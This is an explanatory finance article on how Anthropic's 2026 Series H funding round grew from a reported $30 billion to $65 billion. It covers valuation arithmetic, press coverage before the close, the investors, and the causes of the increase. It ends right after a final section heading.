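# How Anthropic's Series H grew from a reported $30 billion to $65 billion

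## What do the terms of a private funding round mean?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that businesses use for coding and office work and that anyone can use as a chatbot. On 28 May 2026, the company announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors in a funding round called Series H. Earlier that month, the press had expected about $30 billion. Understanding the increase requires some venture finance terms and a little arithmetic.

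Anthropic sells shares to investors, but it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 before the company offered shares to the public, notes that there had been no public market for its ordinary shares until then. In May, the company and its investors therefore had to agree on a price without one from a stock exchange.

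AI developers raise such sums mainly to pay for computing. Newswav's *Anthropic raises $30B, valuing OpenAI rival at $380B* also cites the cost of attracting researchers, and mentions a company forecast that it would burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and break even in 2028. Anthropic has used its cash more slowly than that. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion of it, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. Its commitments to buy computing are much larger. When it announced Series H, Anthropic (2026) listed recent agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Mowshowitz estimates the total computing commitments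 at about $800 billion, but the October filing left the total blank, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

### From first approach to closing

Private companies raise money in rounds labeled by letter, starting with Series A for the first large one. Few reach Series H, because most have gone public, been sold or failed by then. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among those that did.

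A round begins when a company pitches to investors or, if it is in demand, when investors come to it. Gunderson Dettmer's *Venture Financing Process*, a guide by a law firm that works for startups, says an interested investor then studies the team, the market and the product, and makes an offer if it still likes what it sees. During these talks nothing is settled, including the amount, the valuation and whether a round will happen at all.

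The offer takes the form of a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main conditions. It almost always names a sum and a value for the company, and the two sides may revise it several times. The investor that negotiates it, and usually commits a large sum, is the lead investor. Terms can still change after a term sheet is accepted. NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), a model text from the trade association of US venture investors, states that it is "not a commitment to invest". It binds the company only to keep the terms confidential and not to seek rival offers. According to a note at its head, parties often continue negotiating terms between term sheet and closing.

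Allocation is the division of the new shares among investors. The NVCA template lists each investor's shares, percentage and dollar amount, and leaves room for others whom the company and the first investors agree to admit. A round grows most easily at this stage. If investors want more shares than the company planned to sell, it can give everyone fewer than they asked for, or it can sell more. The share price usually stays where the lead investor negotiated it, so selling more shares increases the total raised.

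Lawyers check the company's records and draft the contracts. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* puts the usual time in the United States at two to four weeks from first drafts to signed documents, if the parties have already agreed on a term sheet. A company with enough bargaining power can limit how many questions investors may ask and how long they may take. Signing commits the parties to the price and the number of shares. At the closing, the investors wire the money and the company issues the shares, after which the term sheet no longer matters.

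The total may still grow after the first closing. Many purchase agreements allow later closings, at which the company sells more of the same shares under the same documents to investors who heard of the round late or needed time to raise the money. Gunderson Dettmer gives the usual window as 45 to 90 days. Wilson Sonsini's *Can you have multiple closings in a Series A financing?* gives a range of 30 to 120 days and raises a question of fairness, because later investors pay the original price for a company that may have become more valuable since.

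These guides are written for much smaller companies, but the sequence is the same for large ones, and it explains why a target reported in the press does not cap the round. The target is the amount someone close to the talks expected at the time. Any actual cap is in the purchase agreement, which usually limits later sales so that the lead investor's percentage does not shrink too far.

### Pre-money, post-money and the price of a share

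The *pre-money valuation* is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new money goes in. The *post-money valuation* includes that money. Three formulas connect them with the shares, and Wilson Sonsini's *How do you calculate Series A price per share?* works through all three:

- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised
- price per share = pre-money valuation ÷ fully diluted shares before the round
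- new investors' share = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

A "fully diluted" share count includes every existing share, plus those that could come from employees' options, the pool set aside for future options, and loans that can turn into stock.

For example, a company might have 90 fully diluted shares, 45 of them held by its founder. Investors agree to a pre-money valuation of $1,800, so a share costs $20. The company first plans to raise $200, but demand is strong and it raises $600 at the same pre-money valuation.

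| | Planned round | Enlarged round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $200 | $600 |
| Pre-money valuation | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Price per share | $20 | $20 |
| New shares | 10 | 30 |
| Post-money valuation | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| New investors' share | 10% | 25% |
| Founder's share | 45% | 37.5% |
| Value of founder's shares | $900 | $900 |

The post-money valuation rises by $400 because the company has $400 more in cash. The estimated value of the business itself hasn't changed. The founder's stake falls from 50% to 45% in the small round or 37.5% in the large one. This fall in existing holders' percentage is called *dilution*. It reduces the founder's voting power and share of future growth, but at the round's own price it doesn't change the present value of the founder's shares.

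The effect of enlarging a round depends on which valuation the parties hold fixed. Suppose they had settled on $2,000 post-money and then enlarged the round to $600. The pre-money valuation would drop to $1,400, the share price would drop to about $15.56, and the founder's 45 shares would be worth $700. So a report that a company is raising money "at" some valuation is incomplete until the reader knows whether that valuation is pre-money or post-money.

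### Preferred stock and convertible notes

Investors in private rounds normally buy *preferred stock*, shares with rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. The main one is the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. In the simplest version in the NVCA template, holders either take back what they paid or convert to common stock and share in the proceeds, whichever brings more. Suppose the tiny company closes the $600 round and is later sold for $1,200. Converting would give the new investors a quarter of that, or $300, so they take back their $600 instead. The holders of the other 90 shares split the remaining $600, about $6.67 per share.

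The headline valuation is the price of the newest preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, including common ones. This values every share equally, but Perkins Coie's *Term Sheet Basics* cautions that common stock is generally worth less. Under the NVCA template, the preferred shares convert into common stock and lose their special rights when the company goes public in a large enough offering.

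A *convertible note* is a loan that turns into shares, often at a price that the parties fixed or capped when they made the loan. Suppose the tiny company had borrowed $100 on a note convertible at $10 a share, so the lender can claim 10 shares. If the parties count those shares in the total before the round, the total becomes 100 and the price falls from $20 to $18, which is why Wilson Sonsini tells founders to read the definition of "fully diluted" carefully. At $18 each, the lender's 10 shares are worth $180. A company that carries the note at market value in its accounts must record a loss of $80, even though it has paid no cash.

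The same effect is very large at Anthropic's scale. Rijo reports a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was non-cash charges for changes in fair value. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that the company had to revalue as its stock went up. Notes can also increase the stated size of a round. The NVCA template's line for the amount raised has a blank for loans that convert into the new shares. The company may have received that money, and even spent it, long before the round.

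### Run-rate revenue

Investors want to know what a fast-growing company earns now, and last year's accounts are a poor guide to that. *Run-rate revenue* is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's formula, which a Reuters columnist got from an unnamed source. In that formula, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. A company with $1 billion of usage sales in 28 days and $500 million a month from subscriptions would have a run rate of $19 billion.

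Run-rate revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For Anthropic in 2026, it was much too low as a forecast, and it was also far above the revenue the company had already earned. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and above $30 billion in early April, in announcements that Willison tracked, and above $47 billion in May. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, but a valuation looks far cheaper as a multiple of run-rate revenue than as a multiple of revenue from the accounts.

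### Series G and the numbers before a close

Anthropic closed the round before Series H on 12 February 2026. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led it. Anthropic (2026) announced that the round raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which makes the pre-money valuation $350 billion. The new investors' share was 30 ÷ 380, or 7.9%.

The amount had started much lower. On 7 January, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was in talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion "before the new investment". By 27 January the figure was about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). Anthropic planned to secure $10 billion to $15 billion of it immediately and the rest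 over the following weeks. On 10 February, two days before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) still put the amount at "more than $20 billion".

The amount tripled in five weeks while the pre-money valuation stayed the same, as in the toy example. If the round had stayed at $10 billion, the company would have been worth $360 billion post-money and the new investors would have held 2.8%. Some of the growth may not have been new demand, though, because the $30 billion included part of an investment that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced. Anthropic did not say how large that part was.

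Every figure reported before the close came from unnamed sources. The January article gives the usual reason, that they were discussing private information, and if the term sheet followed the NVCA model, the company at least was bound to confidentiality. Such figures are likely to be rough. A source may know one investor's share but have only a general idea of the total, and may gain from making a round look large or nearly full. Reporters also round and hedge what they hear. One person told Bloomberg in January that the total might change, and the February article cautioned that nobody had made a final decision. The reported figure of "more than $20 billion" was accurate, but the round closed at $30 billion.

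The valuation held up better. The $350 billion in the first report was still exactly right five weeks later, perhaps because a lead investor negotiates the price early, while the list of other buyers stays open, though one round is thin evidence for a rule. However, the 27 January item dropped the words "before the new investment" from the $350 billion valuation, so a reader who took it as post-money would have subtracted the $20 billion and arrived at a pre-money valuation of $330 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), which covered the final announcement, removed the doubt by giving the $380 billion as a figure "including the money raised".

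## What was reported before the round closed?

As with Series G, press reports gave a fairly steady valuation for Series H, but the amount varied. In late April the technology news site TechCrunch put the round at about $50 billion, and the $30 billion figure appeared two weeks later.

### Late April: offers of about $50 billion

By mid-April, several investors had approached Anthropic with offers of funding at a valuation of about $800 billion or higher, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). The company had so far resisted, although one person said it had not ruled out raising money in the coming months.

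Two weeks later, on 29 April, *Anthropic considering funding offers at over US$900 bil value*, by Ghaffary, Mascarenhas and Ludlow for Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic was weighing funding offers that valued it at more than $900 billion. It had not accepted any, and the people who described its thinking said the process was at a very early stage. The article did not say how much Anthropic would raise or whether the $900 billion included the new money.

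The same day, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had received several "preemptive" offers of around $50 billion at a valuation of $850 billion to $900 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic weighs new funding round*. Investors make preemptive offers before a company seeks funding. TechCrunch's article, *Sources*, cited half a dozen people who said Anthropic was finding it hard to refuse money in what could be its last private round before it went public. The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* reported that the board would decide in May.

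TechCrunch didn't specify whether its range was pre-money or post-money, which makes a large difference with $50 billion of new money. If the range was pre-money, the investors valued the existing business at up to $900 billion. If it was post-money, they valued it at $800 billion to $850 billion, close to the offers Anthropic had been resisting in mid-April.

A day or so later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had given investors 48 hours to submit how much they wanted to invest. The article, *Anthropic potential $900B+ valuation round could happen within two weeks*, repeated the figure of roughly $50 billion and suggested that demand might push the valuation past $900 billion. Some early backers, particularly those who had invested in 2024 or before, were skipping the round.

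Garfinkle (2026) also described the 48-hour call in Fortune's deals newsletter, and a market where people wired hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking that the shares were real. In that market, a high figure in the press helped anyone selling access to Anthropic stock.

In its call for allocations, Anthropic asked investors how much they wanted while the price was still approximate, although funding rounds usually set the price first. Nearly two weeks later, there was still no signed term sheet. If investors met the deadline, the company had a good idea of total demand before the press reported the $30 billion figure. None of the reports gave the bids' total.

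### 12 May: at least $30 billion

On 8 May, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering raising tens of billions of dollars over the summer to pay for more computing, according to Claw Times, a small news site. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks to raise "at least" $30 billion at a valuation of more than $900 billion, "not including the investment". One person expected the round to close as soon as the end of the month. The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to raise $30bn at a $900bn valuation*, an account of the Bloomberg story, noted that nobody had signed a term sheet.

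This was the first report to specify whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. If Anthropic had raised exactly $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, its post-money valuation would have been $930 billion, and the new investors would have held 3.2% of the company.

The New York Times reported different numbers on the same day. Mike Isaac wrote that Anthropic was in talks to raise $30 billion to $50 billion at a valuation of up to $950 billion, according to a summary on the headline aggregator Techmeme (*Sources*, 2026). Keegan, who relayed the story for Sherwood News, gave no basis for the $950 billion either.

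The $950 billion figure was probably post-money. A pre-money valuation of $900 billion plus $50 billion of new money equals $950 billion, and the summary on Techmeme compared the figure with $380 billion, Anthropic's post-money valuation in February. If so, the two newspapers' sources agreed about the price, apart from Bloomberg's "more than", and differed only about how much stock the company would sell at that price.

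No outlet explained why the reported amount had fallen from $50 billion to $30 billion. The wording of the reports suggests that they were describing different things. TechCrunch's $50 billion was what investors had offered. Bloomberg later called $30 billion the amount Anthropic "had been targeting", and a company can set a target well below what investors are offering. If so, the Times range ran from the target to the offers. The sources may instead have known different parts of the deal, or the plan may have changed in early May.

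### 14 May: agreed terms and four lead investors

On 14 May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed terms for a $30 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. The story, which Quartz recounted in full, relied on two people familiar with the deal. Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital would lead the round together, each investing at least $2 billion.

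Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that there was no signed term sheet, so the agreed terms imply that the parties had since accepted one, or something close to it. The sources warned that the terms could still change before the announcement. Anthropic was also still talking to other investors about the rest of the round.

Four lead investors at $2 billion each would have supplied $8 billion, or 27% of the reported $30 billion, leaving $22 billion for others. Each lead would have received about 0.2% of the company. The leads' main role was therefore to agree on a price that many other investors would accept.

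Quartz reported that three of the four leads also had ties to Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Dragoneer had invested nearly $3 billion in OpenAI the year before, Sequoia had backed it since 2021, and Altimeter's Brad Gerstner had publicly championed it.

The Financial Times also reported that investors had begun approaching Anthropic only in April and that its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had been talking with potential participants for two weeks. Counting back from 14 May puts the start of his talks at about 30 April, which matches the timing of the 48-hour call.

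Anthropic's revenue helps explain the hurry. The Financial Times reported that the company's run-rate revenue was on course to exceed $45 billion, so a $900 billion valuation was about 20 times run-rate revenue. In February, the pre-money valuation of $350 billion was 25 times the run rate of $14 billion. By this measure, investors were paying less for each dollar of current sales than they had three months earlier, even though the pre-money valuation was more than two and a half times as high.

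Other outlets then repeated the figures, often in shorter form. *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, a mid-May issue of Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter, said Anthropic was reportedly set to raise $30 billion "at a $900b valuation". It omitted the word "pre-money", much as January's coverage of Series G had omitted whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money.

The Wall Street Journal named the same four leads and reported that the round could exceed its $30 billion target, according to *$30B Anthropic round puts IPO timing in view* (2026), an unsigned article published on 17 May by a small news site. The article is weak support for the Journal's exact wording, but Bloomberg reported the same thing more firmly a few days later. The 17 May article ended with the question of whether Anthropic would stop at $30 billion or raise the figure again before the paperwork was done.

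### 22 May: commitments above the target

Bloomberg published its last detailed report before the close on 22 May. In *Anthropic to close over US$30 bil round as soon as next week*, Mascarenhas, Torrence and Ghaffary wrote that investments were "tracking north of" the $30 billion target. They named the same four firms as leads and reported that each would invest roughly $2 billion, while the Financial Times had reported "at least" that amount. Several existing investors also planned to take part, including General Catalyst and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. The parties were still finalizing the commitments, and the terms could change.

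The article also reported that Anthropic had told investors it expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, more than twice the first quarter's figure, and was on pace for its first profitable quarter. The company had also told them that its run-rate revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of June.

Anthropic was also signing very large contracts for computing, including one with Elon Musk's company SpaceX worth nearly $45 billion, about one and a half times the $30 billion round that the press was describing. It therefore had an obvious use for a larger round, although Bloomberg's sources did not give this as a reason for the increase.

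The reported amount hardly changed after that. On 26 May, two days before the announcement, an article by Meyer (2026) in *AI Industry Daily* summarized Bloomberg's reporting as a raise of "more than $30 billion" at a pre-money valuation above $900 billion.

### The reports side by side

Amounts and valuations in the table are in billions of dollars. "Via" marks a report as another publication relayed it.

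| Date | Outlet | Amount | Valuation | Basis | Stage of the deal | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Bloomberg | none given | over 900 | unstated | weighing offers, none accepted | unnamed people |
| 29 April | TechCrunch, via The Standard | about 50 | 850–900 | unstated | several offers received | half a dozen unnamed people |
| about 30 April | TechCrunch | roughly 50 | about 900, perhaps more | unstated | 48 hours to submit allocations | unnamed people |
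| 8 May | Reuters, via Claw Times | "tens of billions" | none given | – | weighing a round | not stated |
| 12 May | Bloomberg | at least 30 | over 900 | pre-money | early talks, no term sheet | unnamed people |
| 12 May | New York Times, via Techmeme | 30–50 | up to 950 | unstated, probably post-money | in talks | unnamed people |
| 14 May | Financial Times, via Quartz | 30 | 900 | pre-money | terms agreed, other investors in talks | two unnamed people |
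| mid-May | Transformer | 30 | 900 | unstated | "set to raise" | earlier reports |
| by 17 May | Wall Street Journal, via an unsigned article | 30, perhaps more | near 900 | unstated | four leads in place | not stated |
| 22 May | Bloomberg | above 30 | over 900 | unstated | finalizing commitments | unnamed people |
| 26 May | Bloomberg, via Meyer | more than 30 | over 900 | pre-money | close expected that week | Bloomberg |

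The table's eleven rows come from fewer than eleven independent sources. Transformer and Meyer repeated other outlets' reporting. The six news organizations that did their own reporting may have called some of the same people, since the 48-hour call had given many investors a version of the terms at once. The agreement on $900 billion is therefore weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests.

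### How the reports compare with the result

The Financial Times was right about the lead investors and the price. The four firms it named on 14 May are the four that Anthropic named on 28 May, when it announced $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. That makes the pre-money valuation $900 billion, the figure the Financial Times had reported. Bloomberg's "more than $900 billion" was slightly high as a pre-money valuation, and the increase that TechCrunch's sources had thought likely did not happen.

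Bloomberg was more accurate than TechCrunch on timing. Its sources expected the round to close as soon as the end of May, and later "as soon as next week", and both forecasts were right. TechCrunch's two-week forecast, counted from about 30 April, pointed to a close in mid-May, around the day the parties were agreeing terms.

The investor list in the copy of the announcement that GIC (2026) published includes General Catalyst but not Founders Fund, which was expected to participate. Founders Fund may have dropped out or invested without being listed.

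The reports were least useful on the amount. Bloomberg's "at least $30 billion" gave only a minimum, which would have fit a $31 billion round as well as the actual $65 billion one. Many readers probably took it for an estimate, because headlines tend to drop the qualifier. Bloomberg's own headline on 12 May was "Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value". The news on 22 May that commitments had passed the target did not indicate by how much. Readers who remembered that Series G had tripled had some reason to be cautious about the $30 billion figure.

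The highest amount reported before the round closed was $50 billion, from TechCrunch in April and at the top of the New York Times range in May. The Times was also the only outlet to give upper limits for both the amount and the valuation, and the final figures exceeded each limit by $15 billion. Anthropic's total included the same amount in earlier commitments from hyperscalers. The sources behind the $50 billion figure probably had a good idea of the new money but did not know, or did not mention, that the company would add older commitments to it, though the match could be a coincidence between round numbers.

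The older commitments from Google and Amazon were public. Bloomberg's two longer articles listed $10 billion from Google, with up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, and $5 billion from Amazon, with $20 billion more over time. The articles of 29 April and 22 May each added that it was unclear whether the two companies would be part of the round. The Financial Times reported that big technology companies were not expected to participate.

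The Financial Times report was wrong on this point if read literally. Its sources may have meant only that the cloud companies would not make new investments alongside the others, which could be true even though the round included the $15 billion. None of the reports mentioned that Anthropic might count money a cloud company had already promised, although Anthropic had done this three months earlier by including part of the Microsoft and Nvidia investments in Series G.

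## How did $30 billion become $65 billion, and who supplied the money?

Anthropic announced a $65 billion Series H on 28 May, more than twice the $30 billion that most of the press had reported. The sum was extraordinary even for such a late round. Two weeks earlier, Roytburg recalled, the defense startup Anduril had shocked its industry with a Series H of $5 billion. Anthropic's Series F, in which GIC was a significant investor (GIC, 2026), had raised $13 billion and its Series G $30 billion, so Series G and Series H each raised more than twice as much as the round before.

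### Who invested

Anthropic sorted its investors into tiers. Four firms "led" the round and six "co-led" it, but the company did not explain the difference. GIC and Coatue, which had led Series G, were among the six co-leads. Anthropic also named 18 "significant investors", so the round may have included smaller ones whose names were not published. The 18 include fund managers that mostly buy listed shares, such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford, and state-backed investors from Singapore and Abu Dhabi. They also include the trading firm Jane Street, which appears among the case studies in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

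Anthropic separately listed three memory chip makers as "strategic infrastructure partners". The remaining $15 billion came from hyperscalers that had promised it before the round.

| Group | Investors | What is public about the amounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Led" | Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | about $2 billion each, from unnamed sources before the close |
| "Co-led" | Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, GIC, ICONIQ, XN | nothing |
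| "Significant investors" | 18 names, including Blackstone, Fidelity, General Catalyst, Jane Street and Temasek | nothing |
| Chip makers | Micron, Samsung, SK hynix | one press report on Samsung |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon and others | $15 billion in total, $5 billion of it from Amazon |

Amazon's $5 billion is the only individual amount that Anthropic confirmed, and it makes up 8% of the round. Adding the leads' reported $8 billion brings the total to $13 billion, or 20%. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists many of the round's investors but gives no individual amounts. In the Korean press, Financial News (2026) cited industry sources who put Samsung's investment at several trillion won, the most of the three chip makers. Three trillion won is about $2 billion, so Samsung may have invested as much as a lead investor.

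Anthropic said it expected to spend the money on safety and interpretability research (interpretability is the study of how a model works internally), on more computing, and on products and partnerships. It did not say how much would go to each.

### From $30 billion to $65 billion

Series H grew 117%, from a planned $30 billion to $65 billion, but the final total includes $15 billion of earlier commitments. The other $50 billion was new money. If the original plan covered only new money, the comparable increase was $20 billion, or 67%, and the earlier commitments account for the remaining $15 billion of the $35 billion increase.

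New money grew more if the $30 billion already included some of those promises. If it included all $15 billion, Anthropic would have been seeking only $15 billion of new money, and it raised more than three times that. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the plan included only Amazon's $5 billion.

| Earlier commitments inside the $30 billion plan | New money planned | New money raised | Growth in new money |
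|---|---|---|---|
| none | $30 billion | $50 billion | 67% |
| Amazon's $5 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion | 100% |
| all $15 billion | $15 billion | $50 billion | 233% |

No source confirms which row is right. The Financial Times reported that big technology companies were not expected to participate, which supports the first row, although the round eventually included their money. Series G is evidence against this row, because Anthropic counted older commitments in that round and could have planned from the start to do so again. The 67% is the most likely figure, but it is an estimate. It also assumes that the whole $50 billion was new, though some of it may have been older loans that converted into Series H shares.

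The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. If TechCrunch's sources were right about the April offers, investors had been willing to supply the whole $50 billion before anyone reported a $30 billion target. In that case, the new money grew only relative to the target, because Anthropic decided in May to accept roughly what investors had offered in April.

### The lead investors' part

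The four lead investors' reported $8 billion would have been 27% of a $30 billion round, but it is 16% of the $50 billion and 12% of the $65 billion.

If the leads kept to $2 billion each, other investors supplied nearly all of the growth, and their contribution to the new money rose from $22 billion to $42 billion.

The four lead investors may have put in more than $2 billion each, because the Financial Times had reported "at least" that amount and nobody published the final figures. To keep their 27% share of the new money, they would have had to supply $13.3 billion, or about $3.3 billion each.

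The length of the investor list is some reason to think they did go higher. Apart from the leads and the hyperscalers, Anthropic named 27 investors. An even split of $42 billion among them would be nearly $1.6 billion each, which is surprisingly close to $2 billion for firms that mostly did not lead anything. Either the leads invested more than the press reported, some of the others matched or outspent them, or part of the $42 billion came from unnamed investors and converted loans, and more than one of these may be true.

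### Why investors wanted more

Bloomberg reported on 22 May that commitments had exceeded the $30 billion target, and Fortune (2026) described "relentless demand" for Series H a few days after the close. According to Fortune, this demand raised fears of financial trickery in the private markets, where sellers could exploit investors' fear of missing out. Neither outlet gave a total for the bids.

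Secondary markets, where existing holders sell private shares to new buyers, offer a rough measure of demand. BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* reports bids that valued the company at about $1.05 trillion in June and asking prices of about $1.15 trillion, 9% and 19% above the Series H post-money valuation. These figures need caution because BitMEX is a trading platform and its article names the wrong lead investors. They also date from after the round and after Anthropic's first formal step toward a public listing, which could have moved the price by itself. At most, the bids suggest that some buyers still wanted shares after Series H.

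#### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by 57% between April and May, during the talks, and it had been only $1 billion in late 2024, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook.

The valuations investors discussed rose much more slowly over those weeks. The table shows each valuation divided by the run rate at the time. The row for the April offers is approximate because they came without a stated basis.

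| 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $350 billion, Series G pre-money | 25 |
| April | $30 billion | about $800 billion, reported offers | 27 |
| May | $47 billion | $900 billion, Series H pre-money | 19 |

Investors who had been ready to pay 27 times run-rate revenue in April could buy at 19 times in May. Multiples tend to shrink as companies grow, because fast growth gets harder to sustain, but this one shrank within weeks. The lower multiple would be a natural reason for investors to ask for more shares.

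Anthropic's revenue growth is documented, but its effect on the size of the round is an inference, and the timing weakens that inference. If investors had already offered $50 billion in late April, the news from May cannot have created that demand. It may still have kept investors from backing out or persuaded Anthropic that it could use more money. Investors may also have seen the company's private figures before the public did.

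Rolfes warned that the $47 billion could overstate Anthropic's revenue. It was a run rate, and Rolfes expected recognized revenue for all of 2026 to be only $35 billion to $44 billion. Anthropic also counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud providers, including the providers' cut. Rolfes estimated that without those cuts, and without sales to Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google, revenue might be $25 billion to $35 billion. The valuation would then be 28 to 39 times revenue.

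Later figures support at least the run rate. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. The second-quarter figure averages $3.9 billion a month, or $46 billion a year, close to what Anthropic announced in the middle of that quarter. Revenue for the first nine months was about $33 billion, so the full-year total would pass the top of Rolfes's range unless sales fell sharply in the last quarter. The gross accounting remains a fair objection to the level of revenue, but it matters less for the growth rate, as long as the share of sales through cloud companies stayed about the same.

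#### The approaching listing

On 1 June, four days after announcing the round, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the US securities regulator. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company could go public as soon as the fall. Lawyers and auditors take months to prepare such a draft, so Anthropic was almost certainly working on it while it sold Series H shares. Many of the buyers probably knew or guessed this. TechCrunch's sources had said in April that the round might be Anthropic's last private one.

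A fund that buys shortly before a listing can hope to sell at a higher price within a year or so, instead of waiting an unknown time for a chance to sell. The fund managers on the investor list fit this pattern, since they are used to holding listed shares. No investor has said publicly that the listing made it buy more, so this explanation is also an inference.

Some evidence points against the idea that Series H was the last chance to buy. Several early backers skipped the round, and BitMEX adds that they were reportedly waiting for the public offering. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for about $93.5 billion, well above the $65 billion raised in Series H. Large institutions could therefore still buy after May, but no longer at the private price.

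#### Suppliers as shareholders

The three memory makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, had a commercial reason to invest. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data, and only these three companies make it in large volumes. StorageNewsletter (2026), a trade publication, interpreted their stakes as a sign that Anthropic expected memory to be a tighter limit than access to processors over the next two years. Anthropic gave a similar but vaguer explanation, saying the relationships would help it expand its computing reliably.

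Other reports linked the investments to existing or expected business deals. Micron, an investor in Anthropic, also has an agreement with the company that covers the supply of memory and storage, joint design work and Micron's own use of Claude, according to Herald Business' *Circular-trading concerns raised as Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix also join Series H*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* reported that people expected Samsung's stake to help it reach a deal to design or manufacture Anthropic's own AI chips.

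The concern about circular trading is that a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. If a chip maker invests $1 billion and Anthropic then spends $1 billion on its chips, the round is $1 billion larger and the chip maker's revenue is $1 billion higher, but little net cash has moved. The chip maker has in effect exchanged chips for shares. That may be a sensible trade for both companies, but the investment is weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than one from a fund that sells nothing to Anthropic.

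The suppliers' participation is documented, but they probably contributed only modestly to the growth. If Samsung invested about $2 billion and was the largest of the three, they supplied at most $6 billion together, less than a third of the extra $20 billion. The limit would be higher if "several trillion won" meant five or six trillion. The original plan may also have already included them. 조 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK하이닉스 빠진 엔스로픽 반도체 동맹…TSMC·마이크론은 대규모 투자*, for the Korean news site Newspim, that of the three, only Micron invested again around the November listing, alongside Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

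### Why Anthropic accepted more

Anthropic had turned investors away in April, and computing costs are the obvious reason it did not do so in May. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said in the announcement that the funding would help "serve the historic demand we are experiencing".

Rolfes puts the SpaceX contract at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for more than 220,000 processors, with a discount until July. The extra $20 billion of new money would pay that one bill for 16 months. Rolfes also calculates that Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second.

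Those ratios also show a weakness in the explanation. Anthropic did not need $65 billion in May to pay its current bills, because revenue more than covered the computing bill. Mowshowitz found in the October filing that the company had also kept nearly all of the money it had raised. Rolfes's statement in June that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital wrongly suggests that the money was gone.

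Anthropic may have needed the money to make its much larger future commitments credible. A supplier that builds data centers for one customer will want to know that the customer can pay even if its growth slows. Cash from shareholders is also cheaper to hold than some kinds of debt. On 31 March, Anthropic had signed an agreement under which Broadcom would accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. On those terms, borrowing an extra $20 billion would cost about $1.8 billion in the first year. Shares carry no interest, but selling them gives investors part of the company.

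Documents show that Anthropic wanted money for computing and that its commitments were far larger than its cash. It is an inference that this made it raise the target from $30 billion. The Broadcom notes support that inference by showing how large the chip bill was, but they also weaken it by showing that Anthropic had arranged to cover part of the bill two months before Series H closed.

Anthropic stated that the remaining $15 billion came from earlier commitments by hyperscalers. This is the best documented cause of the increase and the only one with an exact amount. If the $30 billion plan left those commitments out, including them accounts for 43% of the $35 billion increase. Anthropic's reason for including them is not documented. The simplest explanation would be that the hyperscalers received Series H shares for the money, in which case leaving it out would have understated the round.

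### Why the price did not rise

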